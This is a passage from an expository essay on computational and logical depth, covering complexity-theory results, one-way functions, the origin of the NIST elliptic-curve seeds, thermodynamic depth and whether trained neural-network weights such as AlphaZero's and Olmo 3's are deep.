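Real inputs don't follow the weights 2^(−K^t(x)) exactly. An algorithm that meets the bound is fast on average under every distribution whose probabilities a computer can calculate in polynomial time. An algorithm must meet the bound to be fast on average under every distribution that a computer can sample from in polynomial time, a larger class. Antunes and Fortnow show that, under their hardness assumption, meeting the bound is also sufficient for this larger class.

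Hirahara (2021), in *Average-Case Hardness of NP from Exponential Worst-Case Hardness Assumptions*, used depth to derive a worst-case time bound from assumptions about average inputs. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Suppose that every problem in NP were easy on average for all samplable inputs, and that one could quickly estimate beforehand how long each input would take. Hirahara proved that some algorithm would then solve each of these problems on every input of n bits in 2^(O(n/log n)) steps. That is still slow, but faster than the roughly 2^n steps of an exhaustive search.

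The proof measures depth between two time limits, K^s(x) − K^t(x) with s smaller than t, and uses algorithms whose running time is exponential in this difference. The limits come from a series in which each is a fixed power of the one before. For a string of n bits, K^t(x) can fall by no more than about n bits in total as t rises through the series, so it can't fall far in every interval. If the string has a million bits and there are 20 intervals, K^t(x) falls by no more than about 50,000 bits in at least one of them. The algorithm looks for such an interval and uses its two limits, between which even the worst input is fairly shallow.

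Computational depth is also used in cryptography. *On One-Way Functions, the Worst-Case Hardness of Time-Bounded Kolmogorov Complexity* (Liu and Pass, 2025) shows that one-way functions, which are quick to compute but infeasible to invert on typical inputs, exist exactly when a problem about K^t is hard in the worst case on strings of small computational depth. This restriction fits the average-case theorem, because fast processes typically produce shallow strings. But no algorithm can check that a string satisfies the restriction, and Liu and Pass's follow-up, *One-Way Functions and Boundary Hardness of Randomized Time-Bounded Kolmogorov Complexity*, instead uses strings near the boundary between structured and random.

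### Why shallow tables are of little help

The original paper also tried to explain why two older theorems have the same conclusion for different kinds of sets. Both concern a computer that can freely consult a table in which each string is marked 1 if it belongs to some set and 0 if it doesn't. Richard Karp and Richard Lipton considered sparse sets, whose tables contain very few 1s. They showed that if such a table allowed a computer to solve all NP problems in polynomial time, these problems would have *small circuits*, meaning that for each input length, a fixed logical circuit of polynomial size would give the right answer to every input. Bennett and John Gill proved the same for random tables. Most theorists doubt that all NP problems have small circuits, so neither kind of table is likely to make them all solvable in polynomial time.

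Antunes and colleagues call a set shallow if the depth of its table, cut off at almost any point, is at most some fixed power of the logarithm of the table's length. Sets with nearly empty tables and sets with random tables are both shallow. The time limit is also a power of the logarithm, and it applies to each entry separately because writing out the whole table would take longer. Antunes and colleagues prove that if a polynomial-time algorithm can decide a computable set B by consulting a shallow set, then B has small circuits. B must be computable because a random set is shallow and an algorithm can decide it by consulting its own table, but it has no small circuits.

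The proof starts from an ℓ-bit description of the part of the table that the algorithm needs for inputs of n bits. The algorithm would still give the right answer for every input if some other ℓ-bit strings replaced this description. Since B is computable, a program can list all the strings that work and identify the original description by its position in the list. If there were very few, the table would have a description much shorter than ℓ bits, and so it wouldn't be shallow. The strings that work must therefore make up at least a fraction 2^(−n^c) of all ℓ-bit strings, for some constant c.

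A pseudorandom generator due to Noam Nisan and Avi Wigderson then supplies a substitute for the random table. Simple circuits can hardly distinguish the generator's output from random strings, so at least one seed must produce a table that works. That seed is only polynomially long, and a small circuit with the seed built in can compute any table entry the algorithm needs. Although a random table contains an enormous amount of information, many other tables would have worked equally well.

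A computable set is shallow if and only if it has small circuits. This is good evidence that the measure captures something about usefulness, at least for tables that help a computer make decisions.

### Counting the bits of structure

Two other measures also separate structure from noise, using the length of a description instead of a comparison of time limits. Moshe Koppel's *sophistication* divides a description of x into a program p and data d. The program must halt on all possible data, and the two parts together must be no more than c bits longer than the shortest description of x. The sophistication of x is the length of the shortest p that meets these conditions. For a series of coin tosses, p can be an instruction to print the data, so the sophistication is close to zero.

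Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd's *effective complexity* uses a probability distribution in place of the program p. The distribution must make x a typical outcome, and its description length plus its entropy must be close to K(x). The effective complexity of x is the description length of the simplest distribution that meets both conditions. Suppose x records 10,000 tosses of a coin that lands heads nine times in ten. Describing x takes about 4,700 bits, nearly all of them used to specify which tosses came up tails. The structure consists only of the number of tosses and the bias, which fit into a few dozen bits.

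*Effective Complexity and its Relation to Logical Depth* (Ay, Müller and Szkoła, 2008) proves that incompressible strings have low effective complexity, and that some n-bit strings have an effective complexity close to n. Its main theorem applies to strings that meet a mild technical condition, as most strings do. If such a string x has an effective complexity above a threshold of roughly log n bits plus constants, its logical depth is greater than f(C(x)), where C(x) is closely related to K(x) and f is any increasing computable function with a short description. For example, f(m) could be a tower of m powers, m^(m^(m^…)).

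If some nearly shortest program prints x within f steps, then x belongs to the set of all strings that programs of about that length print within f steps. This set has a very short description, consisting of the length and the formula for f. The string x is a typical member, and describing the set and the position of x in it takes about K(x) bits in total. The uniform distribution over the set therefore meets the conditions for effective complexity and is extremely simple. So a string can have high effective complexity only if none of its nearly shortest programs prints it within f steps.

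This theorem also shows why effective complexity, without further restrictions, is little use for measuring the history of real objects. The list of 50,000 nonces comes from a short program that takes 52 trillion steps, which is tiny compared with a tower of powers. The list is a typical member of a very simple set, so its effective complexity is very low, even though it is good evidence of a lot of work. Vereshchagin and Shen show that the same is true of the output of a long, random program with a reasonable running time, which is a better model of a fossil.

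Sophistication has the same limitation. *Sophistication vs Logical Depth* (Antunes, Bauwens and colleagues, 2013) proves that sophistication agrees with logical depth up to logarithmic terms, once one replaces each running time with the length of the shortest program that runs for at least that long. On this scale, 52 trillion steps and 2^10,000 steps are both very small, because a short program can count up to either number. Sophistication is also unstable in the same way as logical depth. For some strings, a slight increase in c lowers sophistication by three quarters of the string's length.

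A natural remedy is to limit the time for computing the model. Gell-Mann and Lloyd suggested such a limit. Epiplexity, a recent measure of the structure that a bounded observer can learn, is based on one.

### Feasible and infinite versions

Hirahara limited the time in both terms of computational depth, which makes it computable, at least by exhaustive search. But this version doesn't measure a history longer than the second limit, t. If the only short program for x needs more than t steps, x looks random and counts as shallow.

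Doty and Moser defined versions of depth for polynomial-time computation and for machines with finite memory. These versions keep the slow growth law, but they make depth relative to a class of machines. *A General Notion of Useful Information* (2009) proposes a framework that covers all the notions of depth then known and treats compression as only one way to define depth.

Another variant, *distinguishing depth*, compares producing a string with recognizing it. It is the length of the shortest program that prints x quickly, minus the length of the shortest program that quickly accepts x and rejects every other string. With unlimited time the difference disappears, because a program can print x by trying every string until the recognizing program accepts one. Antunes and colleagues prove a slow growth law for distinguishing depth. A fast function that sends at most m inputs to the same output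 can raise it by at most 2 log m bits plus a term of order log n.

In terms of bits, an infinite sequence is strongly deep if K^t − K grows without limit along the sequence for every computable time limit t. James Lathrop and Jack Lutz developed a stricter notion, *recursive depth*. *Depth as Randomness Deficiency* notes that this notion still includes every sequence that would help a computer decide a substantial share of all computable sequences within some computable time limit.

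Bienvenu and Porter found many new examples of strongly deep sequences by studying classes of sequences. They call certain classes deep if the chance of producing the first n bits of any member from coin tosses falls towards zero at a computable rate as n grows. One such class consists of the consistent ways to assign true or false to every statement of arithmetic while keeping the usual axioms true. They prove that every member of a deep class is strongly deep, and that K^t − K grows along each member at least as fast as some computable function. They also show that some strongly deep sequences belong to no deep class.

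Their results depend on the choice of complexity measure. For finite strings, the common versions of Kolmogorov complexity differ only by logarithmic terms. But when Bienvenu and Porter replaced K in the definition of strong depth with either of two closely related measures, they got Bennett's weaker notion of depth, which requires only that no computation with a computable time limit can produce the sequence from a random one.

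The time limit matters just as much. A computer supplied with coin tosses has no chance of producing a strongly deep sequence, but for any single time limit fixed in advance, it has a positive chance of producing a sequence that is deep for that limit.

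## Does a deep object reveal which history produced it?

An object's depth can indicate how long its plausible history was, but not what happened in it. For example, someone could have calculated a million digits of pi with the formula that John Machin used in 1706, or with the much faster series that David and Gregory Chudnovsky published in the 1980s. Both give the same digits, so no computation on the digits will show which one the person used.

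Two histories often differ only in a series of accidents, which add to an object's complexity but not to its depth. Bennett calls the arbitrary parts of a genome "frozen accidents", choices that evolution could just as well have made differently, and is reasonably certain that they take up at least several percent of its coding capacity. Different accidents would have produced a different genome of much the same depth.

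An object is deep only if every route to it from a concise description is long, including routes that a computer could follow but nothing in nature could. Depth therefore describes all the possible histories together and doesn't identify the one that occurred.

Some systems might have only one route to a given state. Stephen Wolfram conjectured that many systems are computationally irreducible, meaning that the only way to learn their state after n steps is to go through all n steps. In *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, Zwirn and Delahaye (2011) considered defining this property through logical depth but rejected the idea, because depth belongs to a single state and each state can have its own shortest program. Irreducibility requires that no single program can compute the nth state for every n without passing near the earlier ones.

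Zwirn and Delahaye give the cellular automaton rule 158 as an example. Simulating 1,000 rows from a single black cell takes about a million cell updates. But every row follows a simple pattern, so a program can write the thousandth row directly in a few thousand steps, and nobody can tell from the row whether the simulation was run. Zwirn and Delahaye saw no such pattern in rule 30. They call an automaton irreducible if every program that computes all its states must also produce data from which each earlier state can be worked out with little computation. Anyone who used such a program to compute the thousandth row would have come close to computing the other 999.

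### Deep, cryptic and ambitious objects

Bennett distinguishes three properties that are easy to confuse. An object is *deep* if it is evidence of a long computation, *cryptic* if its plausible origin is hard to find, and *ambitious* if it takes a long time to run as a program.

The program that searches for the 50,000 nonces is ambitious, since it runs for about 52 trillion steps. Someone could write it in an afternoon, so the program is not evidence of a long computation. Its output is deep if the hash puzzles have no shortcut. Anyone who thinks of the right hash function and first block can hash each nonce once and see that every result begins with 20 zeros, so the output is not cryptic to them. This check takes 50,000 hashes, compared with 52 billion for the search.

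An encrypted message can be cryptic without being deep. Suppose someone encrypts a million zeros with a *stream cipher*, which expands a short key into a long, random-looking string and combines it with the message bit by bit. A short program containing the cipher and a 128-bit key can produce the encrypted message almost instantly, so the message is shallow. Yet to someone without the key, the message looks like a series of coin tosses. To find the key, they may have to try 2^128 keys, which would take about ten billion billion years at a trillion keys per second.

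If the sender encrypts the list of nonces instead, the result is both deep and cryptic. Decryption is fast and needs only the cipher and a 128-bit key, so by the slow growth law it can't add much depth. The encrypted list must therefore be nearly as deep as the original. It still contains all the evidence of the 52 billion hashes, but nobody can see that evidence without the key.

Encrypting an object with a random key of the same length does remove the evidence of its history. Bennett gives the example of a deep string x and an equally long string of coin tosses, r. Flipping each bit of x where r has a 1 produces a third string, y, which is as random as r, so y and r are each almost certainly shallow. Together they are deep, because anyone who has both can quickly recover x. But no amount of computing can recover x from y alone, because y could have come from any string of that length.

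### The seeds of the elliptic-curve standards

In 2000 the US standards agency NIST adopted a set of elliptic curves for digital signatures. Each of the randomly generated curves depends on a 160-bit string called a seed, which the National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied without explanation. Some people suspected that the NSA had chosen the seeds to give the curves a secret weakness. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) quotes a recollection that the seeds came from hashing a joke, perhaps "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". Amateur investigators had searched for the phrase.

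Anthropic's AI model Claude found the actual origin of the seeds in October 2026, in under half an hour. They came from drand48, an ordinary random number generator, which someone had started from the computer's clock. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, confirmed this by reimplementing the procedure, which drew 20 bytes at a time, tested whether they gave a valid curve, and moved on if they didn't. The seed of P-256, one of the NIST curves, was the 1,842nd candidate after a start at 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997.

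Valsorda lists ten published seeds, totaling 1,600 bits, that were generated from six clock readings. Given the generator, which is part of a common operating-system standard, about 300 bits specify the clock readings and the positions of the seeds. The chance that random seeds would have a description that short is less than 1 in 2^1,000.

The seeds are shallow because a computer can regenerate them in a fraction of a second. They were cryptic only because nobody had thought of the right generator. The years 1997 and 1998 contained about 63 million seconds, so anyone who had guessed the generator could have tested every possible starting time on an ordinary computer.

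This origin also makes a deliberate weakness much less plausible. Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange described a way to steer the choice towards a hypothetical class of weak curves, but it required 70 bits of freedom in choosing the seed. Valsorda calculates that the NSA would have had barely 30 bits, even if it could have picked any second in those two years and any of the first 16 suitable curves.

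Part of the history is still missing. In the six runs, 21 candidates pass all the known tests, but only ten appear in the standards. Valsorda suggests that a faulty algorithm may have rejected the others, or that the tests themselves used up some of the generator's output, but finds no explanation that fits well. The published seeds may contain an unrecognized clue to the reason, or no trace of it at all.

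### Destroyed bits and unreachable bits

To separate these two possibilities, let h be a complete record of an object's history and w its final state. K(h|w) is the number of bits you would have to add to w to reconstruct h with unlimited computing time. The process did not preserve these bits in w, so a faster computer can't recover them from w.

With a time limit of t steps, one needs K^t(h|w) bits, which may be many more. The difference,

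K^t(h|w) − K(h|w),

is the number of bits that w still determines but that no short program can extract from it in time. This is the computational depth of the history given the final state.

Suppose a history consists of 1,000 coin tosses, and a process takes them in pairs, writing 0 if the two results match and 1 if they differ. The final state has 500 bits, and 2^500 histories lead to it. Recovering a typical history from the final state requires about 500 more bits, such as the first result of each pair. A program can then quickly compute the second results. K(h|w) and K^t(h|w) are therefore both about 500, and the gap between them is close to zero.

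For any process with a short description, one can estimate the number of destroyed bits from *symmetry of information*, the rule that

K(h) + K(w|h) = K(w) + K(h|w)

up to a term that is logarithmic in the lengths of the strings. K(w|h) is close to zero because a short program turns h into w. So K(h|w) is about K(h) − K(w), the amount by which the complexity has fallen. In the example, this is 1,000 − 500 = 500 bits.

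Natural processes presumably destroy much history in this way. Bennett asks whether Jupiter's Great Red Spot contains internal evidence of a nontrivial past, or whether today's spot is systematically no different from the spot of a century ago. If it is no different, even an ideal observer couldn't recover the history of the intervening century from the spot.

The opposite case is a function that destroys no information but is hard to invert. A permutation f of the n-bit strings sends each string to a different n-bit string, so w = f(h) determines h. Given unlimited time, a program of fixed length can try every h until f(h) equals w, so K(h|w) is at most a constant. The permutation is one-way if f is quick to compute but every polynomial-time algorithm's probability of recovering a random h from f(h) falls faster than any power of 1/n.

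This limits how small the gap can be. Suppose K^t(h|w) were at most c·log n for a typical history, with t a polynomial in n. An investigator could then run every program of up to c·log n bits on w, for t steps each, and apply f to the results to see which one gives w. There are only about n^c such programs, or a billion if n is 1,000 and c is 3. The search would take polynomial time, so f wouldn't be one-way. So if f is a one-way permutation, then for any constant c, the gap must exceed c·log n for almost every history once n is large enough.

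*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu et al., 2026) proves a similar result for *time-bounded entropy*, the average number of bits needed to encode data using the best fast model of it. If a fast model gave the true history a probability of at least 1/n^c on average, one could invert f by sampling from the model. So when f is a one-way permutation, encoding w and then h takes more bits than encoding h and then w, and the difference exceeds any constant multiple of log n.

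The standard definition of a one-way function doesn't guarantee a larger gap than this. Suppose (log n)² extra bits were always enough to recover the history, or about 100 bits for n = 1,000. Trying all the possibilities would take about n^(log n) steps, which is more than any polynomial, so f could still be one-way. A gap that is a fixed fraction of n requires the stronger assumption that inverting f takes exponential time. The 128-bit key example relied on a similar assumption, that nobody can do much better than trying all the keys.

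### When the order of description matters

With a time limit, symmetry of information can fail badly. Describing a random h and then w = f(h) takes about n bits, because w can be computed quickly from h. Describing w first also takes about n bits, but describing h after that takes extra bits, as many as the gap. *One-Way Functions and Polynomial Time Dimension* (2024) credits Luc Longpré and Sarah Mocas with proving that symmetry fails for time-bounded complexity if one-way functions exist.

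A sort of converse also holds. *Asymmetry and Complexity of Nondeterministic Computations* (2026) reports a theorem of Hirahara, Lu and Oliveira about a version of K^t in which programs may use a shared random string. One-way functions exist if and only if symmetry for this measure fails on average over pairs of strings that some fast process generates. So if no fast process hid its history in this average sense, one-way functions would not exist and most modern cryptography would be impossible.

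*Optimal Coding for Randomized Kolmogorov Complexity and Its Applications* (2024) uses another version of K^t, one that allows randomness, to show how symmetry would help an attacker. Suppose someone picks a random h and publishes w = f(h). If symmetry held, a typical h would have a fast description, given w, that was barely longer than the logarithm of the number of strings that f sends to w. A random program of that length would have a reasonable chance of producing one of those strings, so the attacker could invert f by trying random programs.

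Finzi and colleagues looked for the same asymmetry in neural networks. They trained networks on pairs of states eight steps apart in rule 30, which is thought to be hard to run backwards. Networks that predicted the later state from the earlier one reached the theoretical optimum, but networks that predicted the earlier state from the later one consistently fell short of it.

In another experiment, the researchers hid some of rule 30's starting cells and trained a network to predict the result. The computation the network needed to approach the best possible predictions grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, as it would if the network tested every combination of their values. These results are decent evidence that the networks found no shortcut, but they can't prove that none exists.

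Their most history-like experiment used chess games from the website Lichess. Some networks saw the moves and then the final board, and others saw the board first and had to predict the moves. Putting the board first left more unpredictable information, but it also led the networks to learn more structure. With unlimited computing, the total information is the same in both orders, so the fact that many games can end in the same position doesn't explain the difference by itself. The difference disappeared at small computing budgets, where the networks had probably learned only surface statistics.

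### A short program that nobody can find

K^t(h|w) is low if some short, fast program turns w into h, even if nobody can find that program. For example, if h is an 80-bit password and w is its hash, K^t(h|w) is hardly more than 80 bits, because a program can contain the password and print it. That doesn't help someone who doesn't know the password. To find a program b bits long, an investigator may have to try about 2^b programs, which is easy for 20 bits but hopeless for 100 without some further clue.

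Pseudorandom generators show how much K^t and time-bounded entropy can differ. Suppose a generator expands a random 128-bit seed into a million bits. A short, fast program containing the generator and the seed can produce the output, so K^t of the output is at most 128 bits plus the length of the generator and a little overhead. But if the generator is secure, the time-bounded entropy of the output is nearly a million bits. Finzi and colleagues chose time-bounded entropy partly because it describes what the output looks like to an observer who doesn't have the seed.

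Even finding K^t, the length of the shortest fast program for a string, can be hard. Liu and Pass (2020) proved in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* that one-way functions exist if and only if K^t is "mildly hard-on-average" to compute. This means that, for some polynomial p, no fast randomized algorithm computes K^t correctly on more than a fraction 1 − 1/p(n) of n-bit strings. This hardness concerns the exact value, since most strings are nearly incompressible and always answering n will usually be close.

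### Finding a history that fits

An investigator might settle for any history that leads to w. *Low-Depth Witnesses are Easy to Find* (Antunes, Fortnow and colleagues, 2006) proves a theorem that applies to this problem. A *witness* for a logical formula with n yes-or-no variables is an assignment of values that makes the formula true. If some witness has computational depth d given the formula, a randomized algorithm can find a witness in time exponential in d and polynomial in n and t. The total time is polynomial in n if t is polynomial in n and d is at most a constant multiple of log n.

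This applies to histories if the formula expresses the statement "the process turns h into w". The algorithm runs a random program of a suitable length for t steps and checks whether the output is a history that the process turns into w. If not, it tries another program.

To see why this works, suppose K(h|w) = m for a particular history h, so that K^t(h|w) = m + d. Consider all the histories that lead to w and have fast programs of at most m + d bits. A slow program could list them and pick out h by its position. If the list had far fewer than 2^m histories, this would describe h in fewer than m bits, which is impossible. So the list must have about 2^m histories or more, each with its own program among the roughly 2^(m+d) programs of that length. A random program therefore produces one of these histories with a probability of about 2^(−d), up to polynomial factors. If d is 20, about a million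 tries should be enough, up to the same factors.

This holds however many bits the process destroyed, because m cancels out. In the example with 500 pairs of coin tosses, the search succeeds quickly because 2^500 histories fit w. But the chance that it finds the true history is one in 2^500, and w contains nothing that could confirm the match. With a one-way permutation, any history that fits is the true one, but d is too large for the theorem to guarantee a polynomial-time search. Recovering the true history from w alone requires both that the process destroyed few bits and that the gap is small.

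The theorem also has practical limits. Nobody can compute d beforehand, so a search that has failed so far might still succeed. The investigator must check every candidate, and if the process took a month, a check that repeats it takes about a month.

The converse holds under a standard assumption about pseudorandom generators. If a fast randomized algorithm can find a witness, then some witness has low depth, because a good generator can expand a seed of about log n bits to replace the algorithm's random choices. The formula and the seed then give a short, fast description of that witness. Antunes and colleagues show that the converse fails if randomized algorithms can solve every exponential-time problem in polynomial time and a related condition holds, a combination they consider unlikely. Some functions would then be easy to invert with random choices and hard to invert without them.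 The paper puts the depth of the resulting witnesses at n bits, but ordinary one-wayness supports only a depth greater than any fixed multiple of log n, which is enough for the counterexample.

The same paper has a theorem about working backwards in stages. Let c be any intermediate state. Given good pseudorandom generators, and with a somewhat longer time limit t' on the left-hand side,

depth^t'(h|w) ≤ depth^t(c|w) + depth^t(h|c,w) + a multiple of log n.

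If the gap between the final state w and the full history is large, splitting the recovery into two steps can't make both easy. Either the intermediate state is hard to recover from w, or the rest of the history is hard to recover even when the intermediate state is known.

### Measuring the history itself

In 1988, Seth Lloyd and Heinz Pagels proposed a measure that depends directly on an object's actual history. The *thermodynamic depth* of an object is the number of bits needed to specify the path it took to its present state, out of all the paths that could have led there. If that path has probability p given the final state, the object's thermodynamic depth is −log p. Two identical objects can therefore have different thermodynamic depths, even though their logical depths must be the same.

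In the discussion after Bennett's talk, Wojciech Zurek asked how logical depth compares with thermodynamic depth. Bennett returned to the old rock, which is logically shallow because its ageing is quick to simulate. As he understood thermodynamic depth, the rock would have a large amount of it, because its history involved a lot of dissipation.

Thermodynamic depth is closely related to the number of destroyed bits. In the example with pairs of coin tosses, every history that fits the final state is equally likely, so the thermodynamic depth is 500 bits, the same as K(h|w) for a typical history. It is zero for a one-way permutation, because only one history is possible, but it does not measure how hard that history would be to work out. Calculating it also requires the probabilities of the possible histories, which someone who has only the object may not know.

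James Crutchfield and Cosma Shalizi raised a more basic objection in 1999. Thermodynamic depth depends on how one divides a system into macroscopic states, and Lloyd and Pagels gave no rule for doing so. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin 1,000 times. If the states are heads and tails, there are 2^999 equally likely paths to the last result, so the depth is 999 bits. If the states also record the direction the coin points, to the nearest degree, the depth is about 9,500 bits. If the only state is "the coin is on the table", the depth is zero.

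In the discussion of Bennett's talk, Zurek commented on a similar problem with entropy. He said that the observer chooses the macroscopic states, but that observers who can communicate easily will agree on which choices are simple. This narrows the options but still leaves more than one.

Crutchfield and Shalizi also showed that thermodynamic depth grows at a rate equal to the entropy per step of the process run backwards in time, so it measures randomness rather than structure. They proposed using *causal states*, which group all the pasts that lead to the same predictions about the future. A fair coin has only one causal state, because past results don't change the odds of the next toss. With this choice of states, its depth stays at zero however many tosses there are.

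## Are the weights of a trained neural network deep?

The record of a training run shows one way to produce a network's weights and how long it takes. The weights are deep only if every other way of producing them from an equally concise description is also slow. Nobody has proved this for any trained network, so the case for depth, like the case for the fossil, rests on the lack of a known shortcut.

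One version of the logical depth of weights w is the running time of the fastest program that outputs w and is at most s bits longer than the shortest such program, which has length K(w). Suppose a package of code, data and random seed is |R| bits long and reproduces w exactly in T steps. Then, by definition, the depth of w is at most T once s reaches |R| − K(w). But a program that contains the whole file of weights and prints it qualifies once s reaches |w| − K(w), and it finishes almost immediately. If the package is longer than the file, the print program qualifies at a smaller s, so the length of the training run has no bearing on the depth. A training run therefore gives a useful upper limit only if its code, data and seed together are nearly as short as the shortest program that outputs the weights.

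### Self-play from the rules of a game

AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that learned chess, shogi and Go, had an unusually short package. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave it the rules of each game but no games played by humans. Its network takes a board position and estimates the likely result and the most promising moves. The program started with random weights and played against itself, running a search of 800 simulations before each move. It then adjusted the weights to bring the network's estimates closer to the game results and the moves the search chose, and used the improved network in later games.

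The chess run lasted nine hours and produced 44 million games. At 40 milliseconds per search, 5,000 processors could do about four billion searches in that time, or about three trillion simulations. The network had roughly 24 million weights and applied most of them at each of the 64 squares, so each simulation took about 1.5 billion multiplications and the whole run took about 5 × 10^21. At 32 bits each, the weights fill about 750 million bits. The rules, the search and the training program would fit easily in a megabyte of source code, or eight million bits.

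If the run repeats exactly from a short seed, K(w) is at most about eight million bits. Since K(w) can't be negative, the package is at most about eight million bits longer than the shortest program. This proves that, at a significance level of about eight million bits, the depth of the weights is at most the length of the run. It is only a conjecture that the weights are anywhere near this deep, because that would require every program much shorter than the file to take a comparable time. The case for the conjecture is fairly strong, since nobody knows how to get these particular weights without playing the games.

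Finzi and colleagues present AlphaZero as a puzzle for information theory. The rules of the game and the training algorithm are simple to describe, so by the usual measures the weights contain very little information, yet the network plays better than any human. Depth explains part of the puzzle. Like the table of the moon's positions, the weights are valuable because they save their owner from repeating a long calculation.

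A chess *endgame table* is a cleaner example. It gives the result, with perfect play, of every position that has only a few pieces left. To build one, a program starts from the checkmates and works backwards, a method called retrograde analysis. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) uses these tables to distinguish depth from complexity. The rules of chess determine every entry, but filling in the entries takes extensive computation. Building the table requires no random seed, and everyone who builds it correctly gets the same bits.

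The whole table is less deep than it looks, however. It covers about 423 trillion positions with seven pieces, and retrograde analysis takes perhaps a few hundred steps for each. Writing the table takes at least one step per entry, so its depth is at most a few hundred times that minimum. By comparison, AlphaZero's training took almost seven trillion multiplications per bit of weights. A short extract from the table, such as the results of a million scattered seven-piece positions, is a better candidate for depth, because nobody knows how to find those results without analysing a large part of the table or searching far ahead from each position. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that perfect play on an n-by-n board takes exponential time as n grows, but their theorem sets no minimum time for the ordinary board.

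### A language model trained on human text

A language model's training package includes the text it was trained on, so the package is usually longer than the weights. Olmo 3, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient test case because Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (*Olmo 3*, 2025) released the data, code, intermediate checkpoints and training logs along with the weights.

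The larger model has 32 billion weights of 16 bits each, or 512 billion bits (64 gigabytes). In the main stage of training, it processed 5.5 trillion *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) uses a rate of four bytes per token. At that rate, the text takes up 22 terabytes, about 340 times as much as the weights.

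Text compresses well, and a language model can serve as the compressor. A token to which the model gives a probability of one quarter takes two bits to encode, and a less likely token takes more. The receiver doesn't need a trained model, because sender and receiver can start from the same random weights and make the same update after each batch. The model that decodes each batch has then already been trained on all the earlier ones. Strong models average roughly 2.5 bits per token on web text. At that rate, Olmo's training text comes to almost 14 trillion bits, 27 times the length of the weights. To be shorter than the weights, the text would have to compress to about one bit for every eleven tokens.

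Repeated documents make the text easier to compress, and the best web text could appear up to seven times under the recipe. But even if every document had appeared seven times, the distinct text would still take about two trillion bits at 2.5 bits per token, almost four times the length of the weights. This is not a proof, because a compressor with unlimited time might need fewer bits per token. However, a program that repeats the training is very unlikely to be close to the shortest description of Olmo's weights, since the print program is far shorter.

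For some older models, the compressed training text is shorter than the weights. With 16-bit weights and 2.5 bits per token, this happens when the run uses fewer than 6.4 tokens per weight. Olmo's run used about 170. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion weights and trained on 300 billion tokens, which is fewer than two per weight. Its weights fill 2.8 trillion bits, while its text should compress to less than a trillion. If someone could repeat that run exactly, the package would describe the weights in about a third of their length, and nobody knows of an equally short program that produces them quickly. On this argument, GPT-3's weights are a better candidate for depth than Olmo's, although their training took only about a third of the computation.

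Olmo's weights might still have a short, slow description that doesn't spell out the text. A requential code, which a decoder unpacks by repeating a training run, is one attempt to find such a description. There is also some evidence that training makes weights more regular. In *Characterizing Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Tractable Algorithmic Complexity Analysis*, Bakhtiarifard, Wilson and colleagues (2026) rounded weights to a small set of values and estimated their complexity during training. The estimates fell as the networks learned and rose when the networks overfitted, fitting the peculiarities of their examples at the expense of general patterns. But regularity alone doesn't make weights deep, because a pattern that a short program can produce quickly lowers K^t(w) as much as K(w) and leaves their difference unchanged.

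### Depth inherited from the text

Bennett's preferred definition leads to a different result. Because it excludes only programs that are themselves compressible, it can count a program that contains the text. The text must then appear in nearly its shortest possible form, and the running time includes the time it takes to unpack. By the slow growth law,

D_(s + |q| + c)(w) ≤ D_s(text) + T + a small overhead,

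where q contains the training code and the seed. This is a theorem, but it gives no usable upper limit, because nobody knows the depth of the text. If the most plausible explanation of trillions of words of human writing includes the evolution of the people who wrote them, D_s(text) is far larger than T.

An object can acquire depth from its surroundings, because a deep object typically "contaminates" whatever it interacts with. Bennett's example is a beer-can tab he found on the ground outside a hotel. He argued that the tab, although a worthless by-product, had probably made the ground nearly as deep as the civilization that produced the beer.

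The slow growth law, by which a fast computation cannot turn a shallow object into a deep one, makes the comparison with weights precise. Suppose a network, given a short prompt, prints a page of its training text within a second. If the page is deep, the weights must be nearly as deep. The page is plausibly deep, for the same reasons as the fossil, but this has not been proved.

We can learn almost nothing about the training from this kind of depth, since a file containing the page would have it too. After the talk, Lebowitz asked how the tab compared with the Alhambra, the medieval palace in Granada. Bennett replied that the Alhambra was deeper, "but maybe not much", because both contain evidence of the general scope of biological and cultural evolution. By the same reasoning, Olmo's weights may be barely deeper than a single page the network can recite.

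### What training adds

We can isolate the contribution of training by considering the conditional depth of the weights given the training text. The memorized page then adds nothing, because a program can copy it from the text, and the package shrinks to the code and the seed. For Olmo, the package needs a few more lines to run the second stage of training twice, with the data in different orders, and average the resulting weights, as the developers did. Even with ten megabytes of code, the package is 80 million bits long, compared with 512 billion for the print program.

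A training run takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, so Olmo's main stage took about 10^24 operations. The later stages add a few percent. If the run repeats exactly, the conditional depth of the weights at a significance of 80 million bits is therefore at most about 10^24 operations, by the same proof as for AlphaZero. The only known lower limit is the time it takes to write the file. The conditional computational depth at a time limit too short for training could be anything from almost zero to about 512 billion bits, depending on the length of the shortest program that can produce the weights within that limit.

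### Long runs with shallow results

The claim that AlphaZero's weights are deep, or that Olmo's are deep given its training text, depends on whether the computation that produced them was necessary. Sunehag gives an example of a long simulation that is unnecessary. In the cellular automaton rule 102, each cell becomes 0 if it matches its right-hand neighbour and 1 if it differs. Finding one cell's state after 1,024 steps takes 524,800 cell updates by direct simulation. But after two steps, a cell's state depends only on its own starting value and that of the cell two places to its right, because the value of the cell between them is counted twice and cancels out. The same cancellation occurs whenever the number of steps is a power of two. After 1,024 steps, the cell is therefore 1 exactly when its starting value differs from that of the cell 1,024 places to its right, so a short program can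 find its state by comparing the two.

A similar shortcut exists for one kind of trained network. In *Grokking modular arithmetic*, Andrey Gromov (2023) trained small networks to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by a fixed number. Gromov also found a formula for weights that solve the problem.

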